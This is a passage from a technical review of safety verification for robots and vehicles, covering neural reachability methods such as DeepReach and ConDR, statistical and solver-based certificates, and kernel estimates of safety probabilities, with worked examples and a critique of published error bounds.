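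This assumes one can evaluate $H$ quickly, as in the pursuit game, where a formula gives the best turn for each vehicle. Li and colleagues treat systems without such a formula by solving a small optimisation problem at every sampled point. They prove that, under mild conditions, one can treat the resulting controls as constants when differentiating the loss, which avoids most of the extra computation. They tested systems with 2 to 50 state variables. For the two-variable system, the volume of the learned tube differed from that of a grid solution by 0.11 per cent.

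The extra dimensions are useful even for small vehicles. A value function normally assumes the controller knows the state exactly, but real controllers work from noisy estimates. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) add the estimate's covariance to the state (six more numbers for three uncertain quantities) and treat unexpected measurements as bounded adversarial disturbances. In their simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when an ordinary safety filter relied on the estimate.

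### Why a small average loss lets unsafe states through

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a gap in a wall, and the gap is too narrow for it by 0.05 on each side. The vehicle can only choose its sideways speed, up to 0.5, and only its sideways position $y$ on arrival matters. Its margin there is $g(y)=-0.05-|y|$, which is negative for every $y$, so a collision is certain. If $\tau$ is the time left before the wall, the value function satisfies

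$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}=0.5\,\Bigl|\frac{\partial V}{\partial y}\Bigr| ,$$

and the true solution never rises above $-0.05$. But consider the function

$$W(\tau,y)=-0.05-|y|+0.5\,\tau .$$

The function $W$ has the right values at $\tau=0$ and satisfies the equation everywhere except on the line $y=0$, where it has a sharp ridge and is not differentiable. Half a time unit before the wall, $W(0.5,0)=0.20$, which wrongly implies that the vehicle can pass through a gap too small for it.

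A sinusoidal network cannot represent a perfectly sharp ridge, but it can approximate one by rounding it off within a narrow strip. In that strip, the slope in $y$ falls to zero while $\partial W/\partial\tau$ remains 0.5, so the residual reaches 0.5. If the strip is 0.002 wide and the domain is 2 wide, the average loss is at most 0.0005, even though the error in the value is 0.25.

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that, for a system without a disturbance, a function lies on or above the true value if it has the right values at $\tau=0$, has bounded slopes and satisfies the variational inequality almost everywhere. Wrong kinks in such a function can therefore only make states look safer than they are.

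The theorem does not cover games with an opponent, where the learned value seems to be too high in some states and too low in others. DeepReach's loss takes the absolute value of the residual, so it penalises residuals of 0.01 and $-0.01$ equally, although a positive residual tends to push the value too high. Givens and colleagues found DeepReach's value at or below the true one in 66 per cent of states in the pursuit game, and in 47 per cent in a version that describes each vehicle by its own three coordinates. The value was therefore too high in 34 and 53 per cent of states respectively, though this matters only near the boundary of the tube.

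Training data is also sparse near the boundary. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, point out that uniform sampling rarely picks trajectories that only just stay safe. Such a trajectory touches the edge of the unsafe set while moving along it, so they generate these trajectories directly by finding such points of contact and integrating the equations backwards from them. In a car-racing application, adding these states to the training data led to faster convergence and fewer failures, but the method gives no bound on the remaining error.

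The usual summary statistics can also hide boundary errors. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared networks along the boundary and found errors that a comparison of volumes misses. They also found that networks trained on the residual are sensitive to the learning rate. Their method instead fits the network to values computed from short rollouts and from the previously trained time slice. It takes the lower of two estimates to avoid overestimating a state's value.

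### Counting failures in random rollouts

The simplest way to bound the error of a trained network is to test it. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal draw $N$ independent random states from the set that the network marks as safe, simulate each under the network's own policy and count the failures, $k$. They then choose a violation rate $\epsilon$ and a number $\beta$ such that

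$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom Ni\,\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta .$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if a share $\epsilon$ of the set were bad. If this probability is at most $\beta$, then the bad share is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$.

With no failures, only the term for $i=0$ remains, and the condition becomes $N\ge\ln\beta/\ln(1-\epsilon)$. For a violation rate of 1 per cent and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, the right side is 687.3, which gives the 688 clean runs mentioned earlier. If one run fails, the same claim requires 920 runs in total.

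Raising the confidence by setting $\beta=10^{-16}$, the value Lin and Bansal use, increases the required number of clean runs only from 688 to 3,666. Lowering the violation rate to 0.01 per cent at the original confidence increases it to about 69,000. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, although each simulation may take longer for a larger system.

The formula assumes that the user fixes the set and the number of runs in advance. Someone who plans 688 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 920 has had two chances to pass, so the confidence may be only 99.8 per cent. Trying 100 different boundaries on the same sample could lower it to 90 per cent. With $\beta=10^{-16}$, neither practice lowers the confidence much, which is a good reason to do the extra runs.

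The same researchers' earlier method shrinks the safe set until no rollout fails, so a single bad state can remove a large part of the set. The newer condition allows some failures and accounts for them in the violation rate. For the three cars, lowering the assurance from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent raised the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

That trade is attractive on average, but the bad states may not be spread evenly. Their permitted share rises from 1 to 26 in 100,000, and if they all lie in the added part of the set, up to 84 in 100,000 states there could be bad. The added part also lies closer to the boundary, where the safety filter acts.

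Lin and Bansal derive the same condition from split conformal prediction, a general statistical method that calibrates predictions on held-out data. In their derivation, the safe share of the set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. For 688 clean runs, the mean safe share is $688/689$, or 99.85 per cent, but the bound that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence is a safe share of at least 99 per cent. The coverage figure commonly quoted for conformal prediction is the mean, so a reader comparing two papers should check whether each reports the mean or the confidence bound.

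Rollouts can also improve the network before the test. Lin and Bansal retrain it on the closest approach in each simulated run, giving errors that make a state look too safe a thousand times the weight of errors in the other direction. Retraining plays roughly the same role here as the Gaussian process did for a grid. At an assurance of 99.99 per cent, the safe volume for the three cars grew only from 0.782 to 0.80. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, the original network had no safe set at that level, but after retraining the volume was 0.19.

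Like the earlier method, this one comes with a proof only for systems without a disturbance.

### Proving an error bound with a solver

A sample cannot exclude a thin ridge between the sampled points. Solanki and colleagues exclude it by bounding the residual everywhere. They write the variational inequality in an equivalent form, in which the value falls at the rate $H$ when $H$ is negative and otherwise stays constant. Suppose that for all states and times in the domain

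$$|V_\theta(0,x)-g(x)|\le\epsilon_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Bigl|\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial\tau}-\min\{0,H(x,\nabla V_\theta)\}\Bigr|\le\epsilon_2 .$$

Then the error in the value is bounded too:

$$|V_\theta(\tau,x)-V(\tau,x)|\le\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2\,\tau .$$

This is because the residual is an error in the rate of change, which can at most add up over the remaining time. In the example with the gap, the largest residual was 0.5 and the remaining time was 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.25. The actual error was also 0.25, so the bound can't be improved in general. A user who knows the bound can raise the threshold for the safe set from zero to the bound, and every state with a value above the new threshold is safe.

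To prove the two conditions, Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a solver that takes a formula and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that there are none. The formula here describes a violation: a state and a time at which one of the errors exceeds its limit. dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, so it may return a counterexample that is not quite one. If it finds none, however, that is a proof for the whole domain. (The domain has to be large enough to contain the trajectories, since the bound accumulates along them.)

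Training and checking alternate:

1. Train the network with the curriculum until the largest sampled residual stays below 95 per cent of the limit. The loss includes the largest error in each batch as well as the average, because the proof depends on the worst point.
2. Ask the solver for a violation.
3. If it finds one, train again with a tenth of the samples close to the counterexample. If it finds none, tighten the limit by 10 per cent and repeat.

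The test case was a double integrator, a system with a position, a velocity and a control that sets the acceleration. The network had one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons. The solver certified an error bound of 0.30 in 1,367 seconds, then found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds. After three more minutes of training, it certified both 0.27 and 0.243, taking 5,537 seconds for the latter. The next target, 0.219, failed even after more training.

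An error of 0.243 is large. The initial set in this example was the disc $x_1^2+x_2^2\le0.5$, which has a radius of 0.71, and adding 0.243 to the right-hand side increases the radius to 0.86. In the pursuit game, a bound that large would remove nearly everything of interest, since even the state with the pursuer 0.5 behind the evader has a value of only 0.25. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network in practice, and the DeepReach networks of Givens and colleagues have over half a million weights.

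*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026) gives certified results for somewhat larger systems, but for an easier problem with a fixed backup policy and discrete time. The method needs only two properties of the set that the network marks as safe: it contains no unsafe state, and one step under the backup policy never leaves it. By induction, a vehicle that starts in the set and follows the backup policy stays safe forever. Neither property involves derivatives, and for ReLU networks a mixed-integer solver can check both exhaustively.

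Clement and colleagues' main contribution is how they train the networks. Yang and colleagues published a similar training loop in 2025, but it searches for counterexamples by following gradients and can miss whole regions of violations. Clement and colleagues first map the regions where violations are likely, then draw training points from them. The value networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

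| System | State variables | Share of safe states certified | Solver time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 3 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 52 | 1,287 |
| Model racing car | 4 | 62% | 9 | 1,729 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45% | 5 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 70 | 1,732 |

"Safe" in the table means safe under the backup policy for 100 steps, so a better policy might make more states safe. For the robot arm, the older training loop certified 49 per cent and took 7,955 seconds.

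The proof covers a second network that imitates the closed loop, so it applies to the real system only if the imitation is exact on the certified set. Clement and colleagues state this assumption and suggest a safety margin to relax it. For the racing car, the verified model also keeps the width of the free corridor constant, although the width varies on a track with obstacles. In simulation, the car collided in all five runs without the filter and in none of the five with it, but the filter also braked whenever the car left the certified set, and the proof does not cover braking. Five runs without a collision are also weak evidence, since by the binomial condition the failure rate could still be 37 per cent at 90 per cent confidence.

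### Pushing the errors to the safe side

If a network only underestimated the value, it would mark some safe states as unsafe but never mark an unsafe state as safe. ConDR (Givens and colleagues, November 2026) aims for this. It relies on the classical result that a function lies on or below the true value function if it starts at or below $g$, never exceeds $g$ and has a residual of zero or less everywhere. Such a function is called a subsolution.

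One of these conditions needs no training. ConDR sets

$$V_\theta(\tau,x)=g(x)-\tau\,\operatorname{softplus}\bigl(N_\theta(\tau,x)\bigr),$$

where softplus is a smooth function with only positive values. The result equals $g$ at $\tau=0$ and is below $g$ afterwards, for any weights.

For the residual, ConDR replaces the absolute value in the loss with a one-sided penalty,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb E\bigl[\max\{0,\;r_\theta+\epsilon\}\bigr] ,$$

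which is zero as long as the residual is at most $-\epsilon$. The margin $\epsilon$ leaves room for imperfect training, because a residual that misses its target by less than $\epsilon$ is still negative. Givens and colleagues used 0.02 for most systems and 0.085 for a quadrotor.

On its own, this loss has a useless minimum. A network can make the residual arbitrarily negative by letting the value fall steeply, and in a test with this loss alone, the network marked every state as unsafe. ConDR therefore adds the term $\mathbb E[\min\{|r_\theta+\epsilon|,\,g-V_\theta\}]$, which is small only if at each point either the residual is close to $-\epsilon$ or the value is close to $g$. A third term with a small weight discourages residuals far below $-\epsilon$.

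The main theorem concerns the function $V_\epsilon$ that solves the shifted problem exactly, $\max\{r+\epsilon,\,V_\epsilon-g\}=0$ with $V_\epsilon(0,x)=g(x)$. It satisfies

$$V(\tau,x)-\epsilon\,\tau\;\le\;V_\epsilon(\tau,x)\;\le\;V(\tau,x) .$$

The upper bound holds because $V_\epsilon$ is a subsolution of the original problem. The lower bound holds because $V-\epsilon\tau$ is a subsolution of the shifted problem, since subtracting $\epsilon\tau$ lowers the rate of change in $\tau$ by exactly $\epsilon$ and does not change the slopes in $x$. With a margin of 0.02 and a horizon of 1, the exact solution of the shifted problem never classifies an unsafe state as safe and underestimates a state's value by at most 0.02.

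A trained network is not the exact solution. The construction guarantees only that every network's value starts at $g$ and stays below it. Givens and colleagues also prove that if the residual is at most $\delta$ everywhere, then $V_\theta\le V+\delta\tau$, so raising the boundary by $\delta$ times the horizon makes the safe set correct. Under another theorem, a network with a residual of at most $-\epsilon$ everywhere remains a subsolution when the model is wrong, provided that the model error changes $H$ by no more than $\epsilon$. Both results would apply to a trained network if its residual met the required bound everywhere, but nobody has proved this for one of these networks.

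Givens and colleagues instead estimate $\delta$ from 200,000 random points. With 99.9 per cent confidence, their estimate holds on 99 per cent of the domain. It was 0.004 for the pursuit game (0.018 for DeepReach), 0.054 for the three cars (0.083) and 0.158 for the quadrotor (0.231). These figures are useful for comparing networks, but they do not certify the shifted sets. In the example with the gap, the strip with the large residual filled 0.1 per cent of the domain, so an estimate that ignores the worst 1 per cent would give $\delta=0$ even though the value was off by 0.25.

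In tests on the pursuit game, which the benchmark literature calls Air3D, DeepReach misclassified 0.22 per cent of the unsafe states as safe and ConDR 0.09 per cent, averaged over five training runs. Four of the five ConDR runs made no such error. The fifth must therefore have misclassified about 0.45 per cent, twice DeepReach's average, so one should test the network one intends to use rather than rely on the method's average.

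Givens and colleagues also used each network as a safety filter around a controller that flies straight ahead. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision. In the games, the starting states were safe according to a grid solution. No such solution exists for the three cars and the quadrotor, so a collision may have been unavoidable from some of their starting states.

| System and opponent | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
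|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Air3D, pursuer steers straight at the evader | 0.178 | 0.046 | 0.000 |
| Air3D, pursuer uses a learned value function | 0.215 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| Same game in six coordinates, straight pursuer | 0.140 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Same game in six coordinates, learned pursuer | 0.160 | 0.098 | 0.078 |
| Three cars, 9 state variables, no opponent | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.042 |
| Quadrotor, 13 state variables, no opponent | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.052 |

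The drop from 0.046 to 0.000 on Air3D is the best result, and the filter intervened in 5.5 per cent of time steps, up from 5.4 per cent. Each network was tested from 400 starts. By the binomial condition, 400 runs without a failure show with 99.9 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1.7 per cent, but this bound holds only against a pursuer that steers straight at the evader.

On the quadrotor, the DeepReach filter was barely better than no filter. Out of 400 starts, about 34 ended in a collision without a filter, 32 with DeepReach and 21 with ConDR. ConDR intervened in 1.4 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.6 per cent for DeepReach.

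The six-coordinate results are the most troubling because the evader lost from 7.8 per cent of safe starts against the learned pursuer, even though ConDR's safe set was nearly perfect, with only 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states called safe. The likely explanation is that the filter steers by the slope of the network's output, which can be wrong even when the boundary is right. Verifying such a filter therefore requires testing the policy as well as the set.

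The one-sided loss accounts for only part of the improvement. When Givens and colleagues kept the old two-sided loss and changed only the output formula, so that the value could not exceed $g$, collisions on Air3D fell from 0.046 to 0.019. They also compared the methods after shifting each boundary until at most 1 per cent of the unsafe states passed as safe. ConDR's unsafe set was then 2 per cent smaller than DeepReach's on Air3D and slightly larger on the problem with six coordinates. One-sided training did better than a simple shift at preventing collisions. DeepReach could match ConDR's zero collisions on Air3D with a higher threshold, but its filter then intervened 60 to 80 per cent more often.

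As the theorem suggests, collisions stayed about constant until the model's speed errors reached the size of $\epsilon$, and then rose. The standard margin tolerates an error of 2 per cent in each vehicle's speed, which is not much for a real vehicle. A larger margin tolerates larger errors but makes the safe set less accurate.

MADR lost far less often than DeepReach in the previous section's games, but it did worse in these tests, with a collision rate of 0.090 on Air3D against DeepReach's 0.046. The two studies used different opponents and starts, and their training budgets may also differ. Given the sensitivity to training settings that Lee and colleagues describe, a ranking of these methods from a single paper deserves little trust.

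Jang and Xiao independently developed a similar training method for vehicles that meet a new arrangement of obstacles each time. Their network takes as input only the obstacles near the vehicle. Training enlarges the claimed safe set while penalising positive residuals, and it replays the worst violations found so far. In nine obstacle settings for a simple car, the network classified no unsafe state as safe, within the accuracy of the grid, and its policy never collided. DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene collided in 0.2 to 0.7 per cent of runs.

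On a quadrotor with ten state variables, their collision rates were between 0.004 and 0.16 per cent. In the room with densely packed obstacles, the network recognised only 79 per cent of the states that a simulation search had found safe, because it merges obstacles when more than six are nearby. Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee for the trained network, since the condition on the residual is again only a training target.

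## Estimating the probability of staying safe from observed transitions

DeepReach and its successors compute a worst case from known equations of motion. An engineer may have no equations and no adversary to consider, only a machine running a finished policy and a log of its behavior. The engineer then needs to estimate how likely the closed loop is to stay safe for the next $T$ steps. Thorpe and Oishi (2019), in *Model-Free Stochastic Reachability Using Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, estimate this probability from the log without first fitting a model of the motion.

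The log consists of $M$ transitions $(x_i,y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a state and $y_i$ is the state one step later. All must come from the policy under test. They need not form complete runs, but the theory assumes that they are independent.

If an engineer can start the machine in the state of interest as often as necessary, ordinary rollouts are better than the kernel estimate. Recording 2,500 transitions takes the same effort as 500 rollouts of five steps. Those rollouts estimate a safety probability of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.013, regardless of the number of dimensions. The kernel estimate is useful when nobody can reset the machine to that state, or when one log must be used to estimate the probability for many starting states.

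### Staying safe, arriving, and arriving at the end

Suppose a vehicle is 0, 1 or 2 metres from the centre of its lane, and any distance over 1.5 metres is unsafe. Under the policy, a vehicle at 0 is equally likely to stay there or move to 1, and one at 1 is equally likely to move to 0 or 2.

Write $P_t(x)$ for the probability of being safe from step $t$ to the end, starting from state $x$ at step $t$. With $\mathbf 1_S(x)$ equal to 1 if $x$ is safe and 0 otherwise, one can compute it backwards from the last step:

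$$P_T(x)=\mathbf 1_S(x),\qquad P_t(x)=\mathbf 1_S(x)\,\mathbb E\bigl[P_{t+1}(y)\mid x\bigr].$$

For two steps, $P_1(0)=1$ and $P_1(1)=0.5$, so $P_0(0)=0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$.

Often the vehicle should also get somewhere. If it has to be in a target set $G$ at the last step and safe until then, the recursion starts from $\mathbf 1_G$ instead of $\mathbf 1_S$ and is otherwise the same. The literature calls this the terminal-hitting time problem. In the first-hitting time problem, the vehicle may reach the target at any step, as long as it is safe until it arrives:

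$$H_T(x)=\mathbf 1_G(x),\qquad H_t(x)=\mathbf 1_G(x)+\mathbf 1_{S\setminus G}(x)\,\mathbb E\bigl[H_{t+1}(y)\mid x\bigr].$$

With the lane centre as the target, the three probabilities over two steps are:

| Start | Stay safe | Be at the centre at the end | Reach the centre at any time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 m | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 m | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Thorpe and Oishi's papers call all of these "safety probability", so readers have to check which one a number refers to. The 1.00 in the last column is consistent with a 25 per cent chance of leaving the lane, because the first-hitting problem doesn't count anything that happens after the system reaches its target.

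### The conditional mean embedding

The recursion needs the expected value of a function one step ahead, and without a model nobody can compute that expectation. The conditional mean embedding makes it possible to learn it. For each state $x$ it is the function

$$\mu_x=\mathbb E\bigl[k(y,\cdot)\mid x\bigr],$$

the average of the similarity bumps centred on the possible next states. From offset 0 the vehicle goes to 0 or 1, so $\mu_0$ is half a bump at 0 plus half a bump at 1. By the reproducing property, $\langle f,\mu_x\rangle=\mathbb E[f(y)\mid x]$ for every function $f$ in the RKHS. One object per state therefore contains the expectations of all these functions. With a squared-exponential kernel, different distributions always have different embeddings, so no information about the distribution gets lost.

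To estimate the embedding, one looks for a map from states to functions that comes close to the observed bumps without being too complex:

$$\min_{\mu}\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\bigl\|k(y_i,\cdot)-\mu_{x_i}\bigr\|^2+\lambda\|\mu\|^2 .$$

The number $\lambda>0$ sets the price of complexity. The solution is a weighted sum of the observed bumps,

$$\hat\mu_x=\sum_{i=1}^M w_i(x)\,k(y_i,\cdot),\qquad w(x)=(K+\lambda M I)^{-1}k_x ,$$

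with $K$ and $k_x$ as in Gaussian process regression, computed here from the starting states $x_i$. The estimated expectation of a function is then $\sum_i w_i(x)f(y_i)$, a weighted sum of its values at the observed next states. These are the weights of a Gaussian process prediction with noise variance $\lambda M$. Each backward step is therefore an ordinary kernel regression of the numbers $P_{t+1}(y_i)$ on the states $x_i$.

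(In general the kernel compares pairs of state and action. Under a fixed policy without randomness the state determines the action, so the action can drop out.)

The complete procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the kernel matrix $K$ from the starting states.
2. Compute the weights $w(y_j)$ for every observed next state $y_j$, and $w(x)$ for the state of interest. They serve for all time steps, because the policy does not change.
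3. Set $\hat P_T(y_j)$ to 1 for each safe $y_j$ and 0 for each unsafe one.
4. Going backwards, set $\hat P_t(y_j)=\mathbf 1_S(y_j)\sum_i w_i(y_j)\hat P_{t+1}(y_i)$, and at step 0 do the same for $x$.

### Four transitions and two steps

Suppose the log of the vehicle contains the transitions $0\to0$, $0\to1$, $1\to0$ and $1\to2$. With a length scale of 1, offsets one metre apart have a similarity of 0.607. With $\lambda=0.01$, the term $\lambda M$ is 0.04, and the matrix to invert is

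$$K+0.04\,I=\begin{pmatrix}1.04&1&0.607&0.607\\1&1.04&0.607&0.607\\0.607&0.607&1.04&1\\0.607&0.607&1&1.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $x=0$ the similarities are $k_0=(1,\,1,\,0.607,\,0.607)$. Solving for the weights gives

$$w(0)=(0.485,\;0.485,\;0.009,\;0.009),\qquad w(1)=(0.009,\;0.009,\;0.485,\;0.485).$$

The two transitions that started at 0 get almost all of the weight for $x=0$. At the last step, the next states $0,1,0,2$ have the values $1,1,1,0$. One step earlier,

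$$\hat P_1(0)=0.485+0.485+0.009=0.979,\qquad \hat P_1(1)=0.009+0.009+0.485=0.503,$$

and $\hat P_1(2)=0$ because 2 is unsafe. At step 0,

$$\hat P_0(0)=0.485\times0.979+0.485\times0.503+0.009\times0.979+0.009\times0=0.727 .$$

The exact value is 0.75. Most of the shortfall arises because the weights sum to 0.988 instead of 1, so the recursion loses a little at each step. The loss grows quickly with $\lambda$, and the estimate falls to 0.56 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.13 for $\lambda=1$.

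Far from the data, all the weights vanish and the estimate shrinks towards zero, so an estimate of zero may only mean that no transitions were observed nearby. This shrinkage errs on the side of caution when estimating the probability of staying safe, but it would understate the risk when estimating the probability of *collision*.

Thorpe and Oishi's 2019 formula contains a normalising constant. Dividing the weights by their sum raises the estimate in the example to 0.745 for $\lambda=0.01$ and to 0.65 for $\lambda=1$. Their later papers omit the constant from the printed formula, although some of the results are hard to explain without it. With 2,500 transitions spread over a square of side 2.2, a length scale of 0.1 and $\lambda=1$, the raw weights sum to about 0.013, so every estimated expectation would be close to zero. Checking this sum is a good first step for anyone reimplementing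 the method.

Normalised weights can still be negative, which can push the estimate outside the range from 0 to 1. At an offset of $-1$ in the example, with $\lambda=0.01$, the transition into the unsafe state has a normalised weight of $-0.37$, so the estimated probability of being safe after one step is 1.37. Clipping the estimate to the range never increases the error, because the true probability lies inside it, but clipping 1.37 to 1 makes an extrapolation look like certainty. This problem disappears with a large $\lambda$, because the normalised weights approach the similarities divided by their sum, which gives a plain weighted average.

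### Errors against a known answer

Most of the accuracy tests use a double integrator. The policy always applies zero acceleration, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs both position and velocity at every step. The safe set is all states with both position and velocity between $-1$ and 1. The system is small enough for dynamic programming to carry out the exact recursion on a fine grid with the true distribution.

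The table includes Thorpe and Oishi's original test, one from *Approximate Stochastic Reachability for High Dimensional Systems* (Thorpe, Sivaramakrishnan and Oishi, 2019), where the target is the inner square of side 1, and one from *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings* (Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi, 2020).

| Question | Transitions | Steps | Largest error | Kernel method | Dynamic programming |
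|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay safe (2019) | 1,024 | 3 | 0.074 | 0.43 s | 31.76 s |
| Reach target at any time (2019) | 2,500 | 5 | 0.075 | 2.30 s | 65.78 s |
| Stay safe (2020) | 2,500 | 5 | 0.116 | not reported | not reported |

In the last test the average error was 0.012, so the error at most states was far below the maximum. In the first test the errors were largest along ridges near two corners of the safe set, where the vehicle is close to the edge and moving outwards. An estimate that may be off by 0.1 there is of little use to a verifier who requires a safety probability of 0.99.

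Two of the tests in the 2020 work use a neural network as the controller. Both systems are cart-poles, in which a cart moves to balance a pole, although the abstract mentions a pendulum. The procedure needs only the transitions, so it doesn't use the network's internals.

In the linearised version, the cart must stay within 0.7 of the centre with a speed of at most 1, and the pole must stay within 30 degrees of upright. After ten steps of 0.2 seconds, the pole must be within 0.05 radians of upright. From 12,234 transitions, Thorpe and colleagues estimated a high probability of success across the whole permitted range of angles. The nonlinear version has no unsafe set, and the controller succeeds if the pole is near upright after 600 steps of 0.015 seconds. With 10,000 transitions, they found that the neural network controller succeeds from a small range of angles and does better when the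 pole starts on one side than on the other.

The accuracy of the cart-pole estimates is unknown because nobody compared them with an exact solution or with fresh rollouts. All the transitions in each test came from ten simulated runs, so they are far from independent. A working controller also keeps the pole near upright for most of a long run, so few of the transitions are near the edge of the safe set.

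It is also unclear how the noise enters the equations. If it is added to the state after each step with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the double integrator, even a perfect controller would end within 0.05 radians only 38 per cent of the time. The high probabilities suggest that the noise enters differently, perhaps scaled by the time step. This kind of quick calculation gives an upper limit on any terminal-hitting probability, so it is worth doing before trusting an estimate.

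### What the million-dimensional result shows

Since the kernel matrix does not grow with the number of state variables, extra dimensions only make each distance between two states slower to compute. Thorpe and Oishi computed a safety probability for a chain of 10,000 integrators, which has far too many dimensions for a grid, in 30.53 seconds.

Thorpe and colleagues then analyzed a system with 1,020,000 dimensions, a swarm of 170,000 quadrotors with six state variables each. Every quadrotor has to reach a certain altitude while staying in its own vertical tube. They used 1,000 transitions, a single initial state and a single time step. The plain method took 1.23 hours, and a faster version took 44.59 seconds.

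They do not report an error for this case, and there is reason to think the estimate carries little information. With their length scale of 0.1, two swarm states that differ by just 0.001 in every coordinate are about 1.01 apart and have a similarity of $e^{-51}$. Unless the sampled states nearly coincide with the initial state, their weights are practically zero or, after normalisation, the nearest sample determines the estimate.

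The quadrotors do not influence each other, which makes the problem tractable. If their noise is also independent, the swarm's probability of success is the product of 170,000 individual probabilities, each of which involves only six dimensions. But the kernel method does not use this structure. Multiplying individual estimates would also require them to be extremely accurate, because a success probability of 0.99999 for each quadrotor gives only 0.18 for the whole swarm. Thorpe and Oishi point out that high-dimensional systems may need prohibitively many samples.

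### Random Fourier features

The plain method inverts a kernel matrix, which takes on the order of $M^3$ operations for $M$ transitions. For the cart-pole's 12,234 transitions, the matrix alone takes up 1.2 gigabytes.

Random Fourier features replace the kernel with an average of cosines. Any kernel that depends only on the difference between two points is, up to scale, an average of $\cos(\omega\cdot(x-x'))$ over random frequencies $\omega$. For the squared-exponential kernel these frequencies follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $1/\ell$. Drawing $D$ of them gives

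$$k(x,x')\approx\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^D\cos\bigl(\omega_j\cdot(x-x')\bigr).$$

Each state then becomes a list of $D$ numbers, $\sqrt2\cos(\omega_j\cdot x+b_j)$ with random shifts $b_j$, and similarities become scaled inner products of these lists. The matrix to invert is now $D\times D$ instead of $M\times M$, and the whole calculation takes about $MD^2$ operations. For 100,000 transitions and 1,000 features, that is $10^{11}$ operations instead of $10^{15}$.

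The saving depends on having fewer features than transitions, but the published tests used more. With 15,000 features and 2,500 transitions, the computation for the double integrator took 22.94 seconds instead of 2.30, and the largest error rose from 0.075 to 0.091. The computation for a single quadrotor took 15.24 seconds instead of 0.62.

Only the swarm became faster, which is surprising because projecting 1,000 states onto 15,000 frequencies takes about 15 times as many multiplications as computing all their pairwise distances. The speedup presumably comes from the software, which computes one large matrix product much more efficiently than a million separate distances.

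### Confidence bounds

An estimate is not a guarantee, so Thorpe and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a single estimated expectation. It depends on the state and is tighter where there are more data. For the squared-exponential kernel it simplifies to

$$B(x)=2\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(x)^2}+\frac3\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}} .$$

If 100 nearby transitions share the weight equally, the first term is 0.2. The second term is the same everywhere. The paper gives the bound with probability $1-\delta/2$ over the draw of the data, but the proof combines two events that can each fail with probability $\delta/2$, so it supports only $1-\delta$. Its choice of $\delta=0.1$ therefore means 90 per cent confidence.

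The paper's lemma shows that the error in the safety probability over $T$ steps is at most $T$ times the bound, but the plots show the estimate plus and minus a single $B(x)$. The paper describes the gap between the upper and lower limits as small but gives no figures. The second term is easy to calculate for $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, and any smaller $\lambda$ makes it larger.

| System | Transitions | Steps $T$ | Second term, one step | Second term times $T$ |
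|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Double integrator | 2,500 | 5 | 0.073 | 0.37 |
| Linearised cart-pole | 12,234 | 10 | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| Nonlinear cart-pole | 10,000 | 600 | 0.037 | 22 |

A bound of 22 on the error of a probability is uninformative, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The estimate converges only if $\lambda$ shrinks as the dataset grows, but shrinking $\lambda$ loosens the bound. With $\lambda=1/\sqrt M$, the second term is 3.67 for every $M$.

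The derivation also has a gap that more data cannot close. It replaces the true expectation with the average of the estimate over fresh datasets, which would be correct only if the estimator were unbiased. The penalty $\lambda$ biases the estimator towards zero, and the formula has no term for this bias. With a million transitions in the same proportions as the four in the lane example and $\lambda=0.1$, the bound at $x=0$ is 0.04. But for the function $k(\cdot,0)$, which meets all the assumptions, the true expectation is 0.80 and the estimate is 0.69, an error of 0.12.

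Another step bounds the influence of one transition by treating an operator on the whole feature space as a single number. Standard stability arguments give a similar bound with a larger factor, so this step seems repairable.

The bound also assumes that every value function lies in the RKHS with a norm of at most 1. The recursion starts from a function that jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the safe set, but the squared-exponential kernel's RKHS contains no functions with jumps or kinks. It also contains no constant functions other than zero, as Thorpe and Oishi (2022) note in *SOCKS*, so it excludes even a safety probability of 1 everywhere. The limit on the norm is also far too low. With a length scale of 0.1, a function that equals 1 at 25 points spaced 0.5 apart across the double integrator's safe set has a norm of at least about 5, and the bound would have to grow by the same factor.

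The estimates can still be good, because each backward step only has to approximate the *expected* value as a function of the current state, and noise smooths that function even where the value itself jumps. But the jump removes the basis for the error bound. The convergence rate in the earlier papers has a similar weakness because it relies on a theorem for finite-dimensional spaces, which does not cover the squared-exponential kernel, as Thorpe and Oishi acknowledge.

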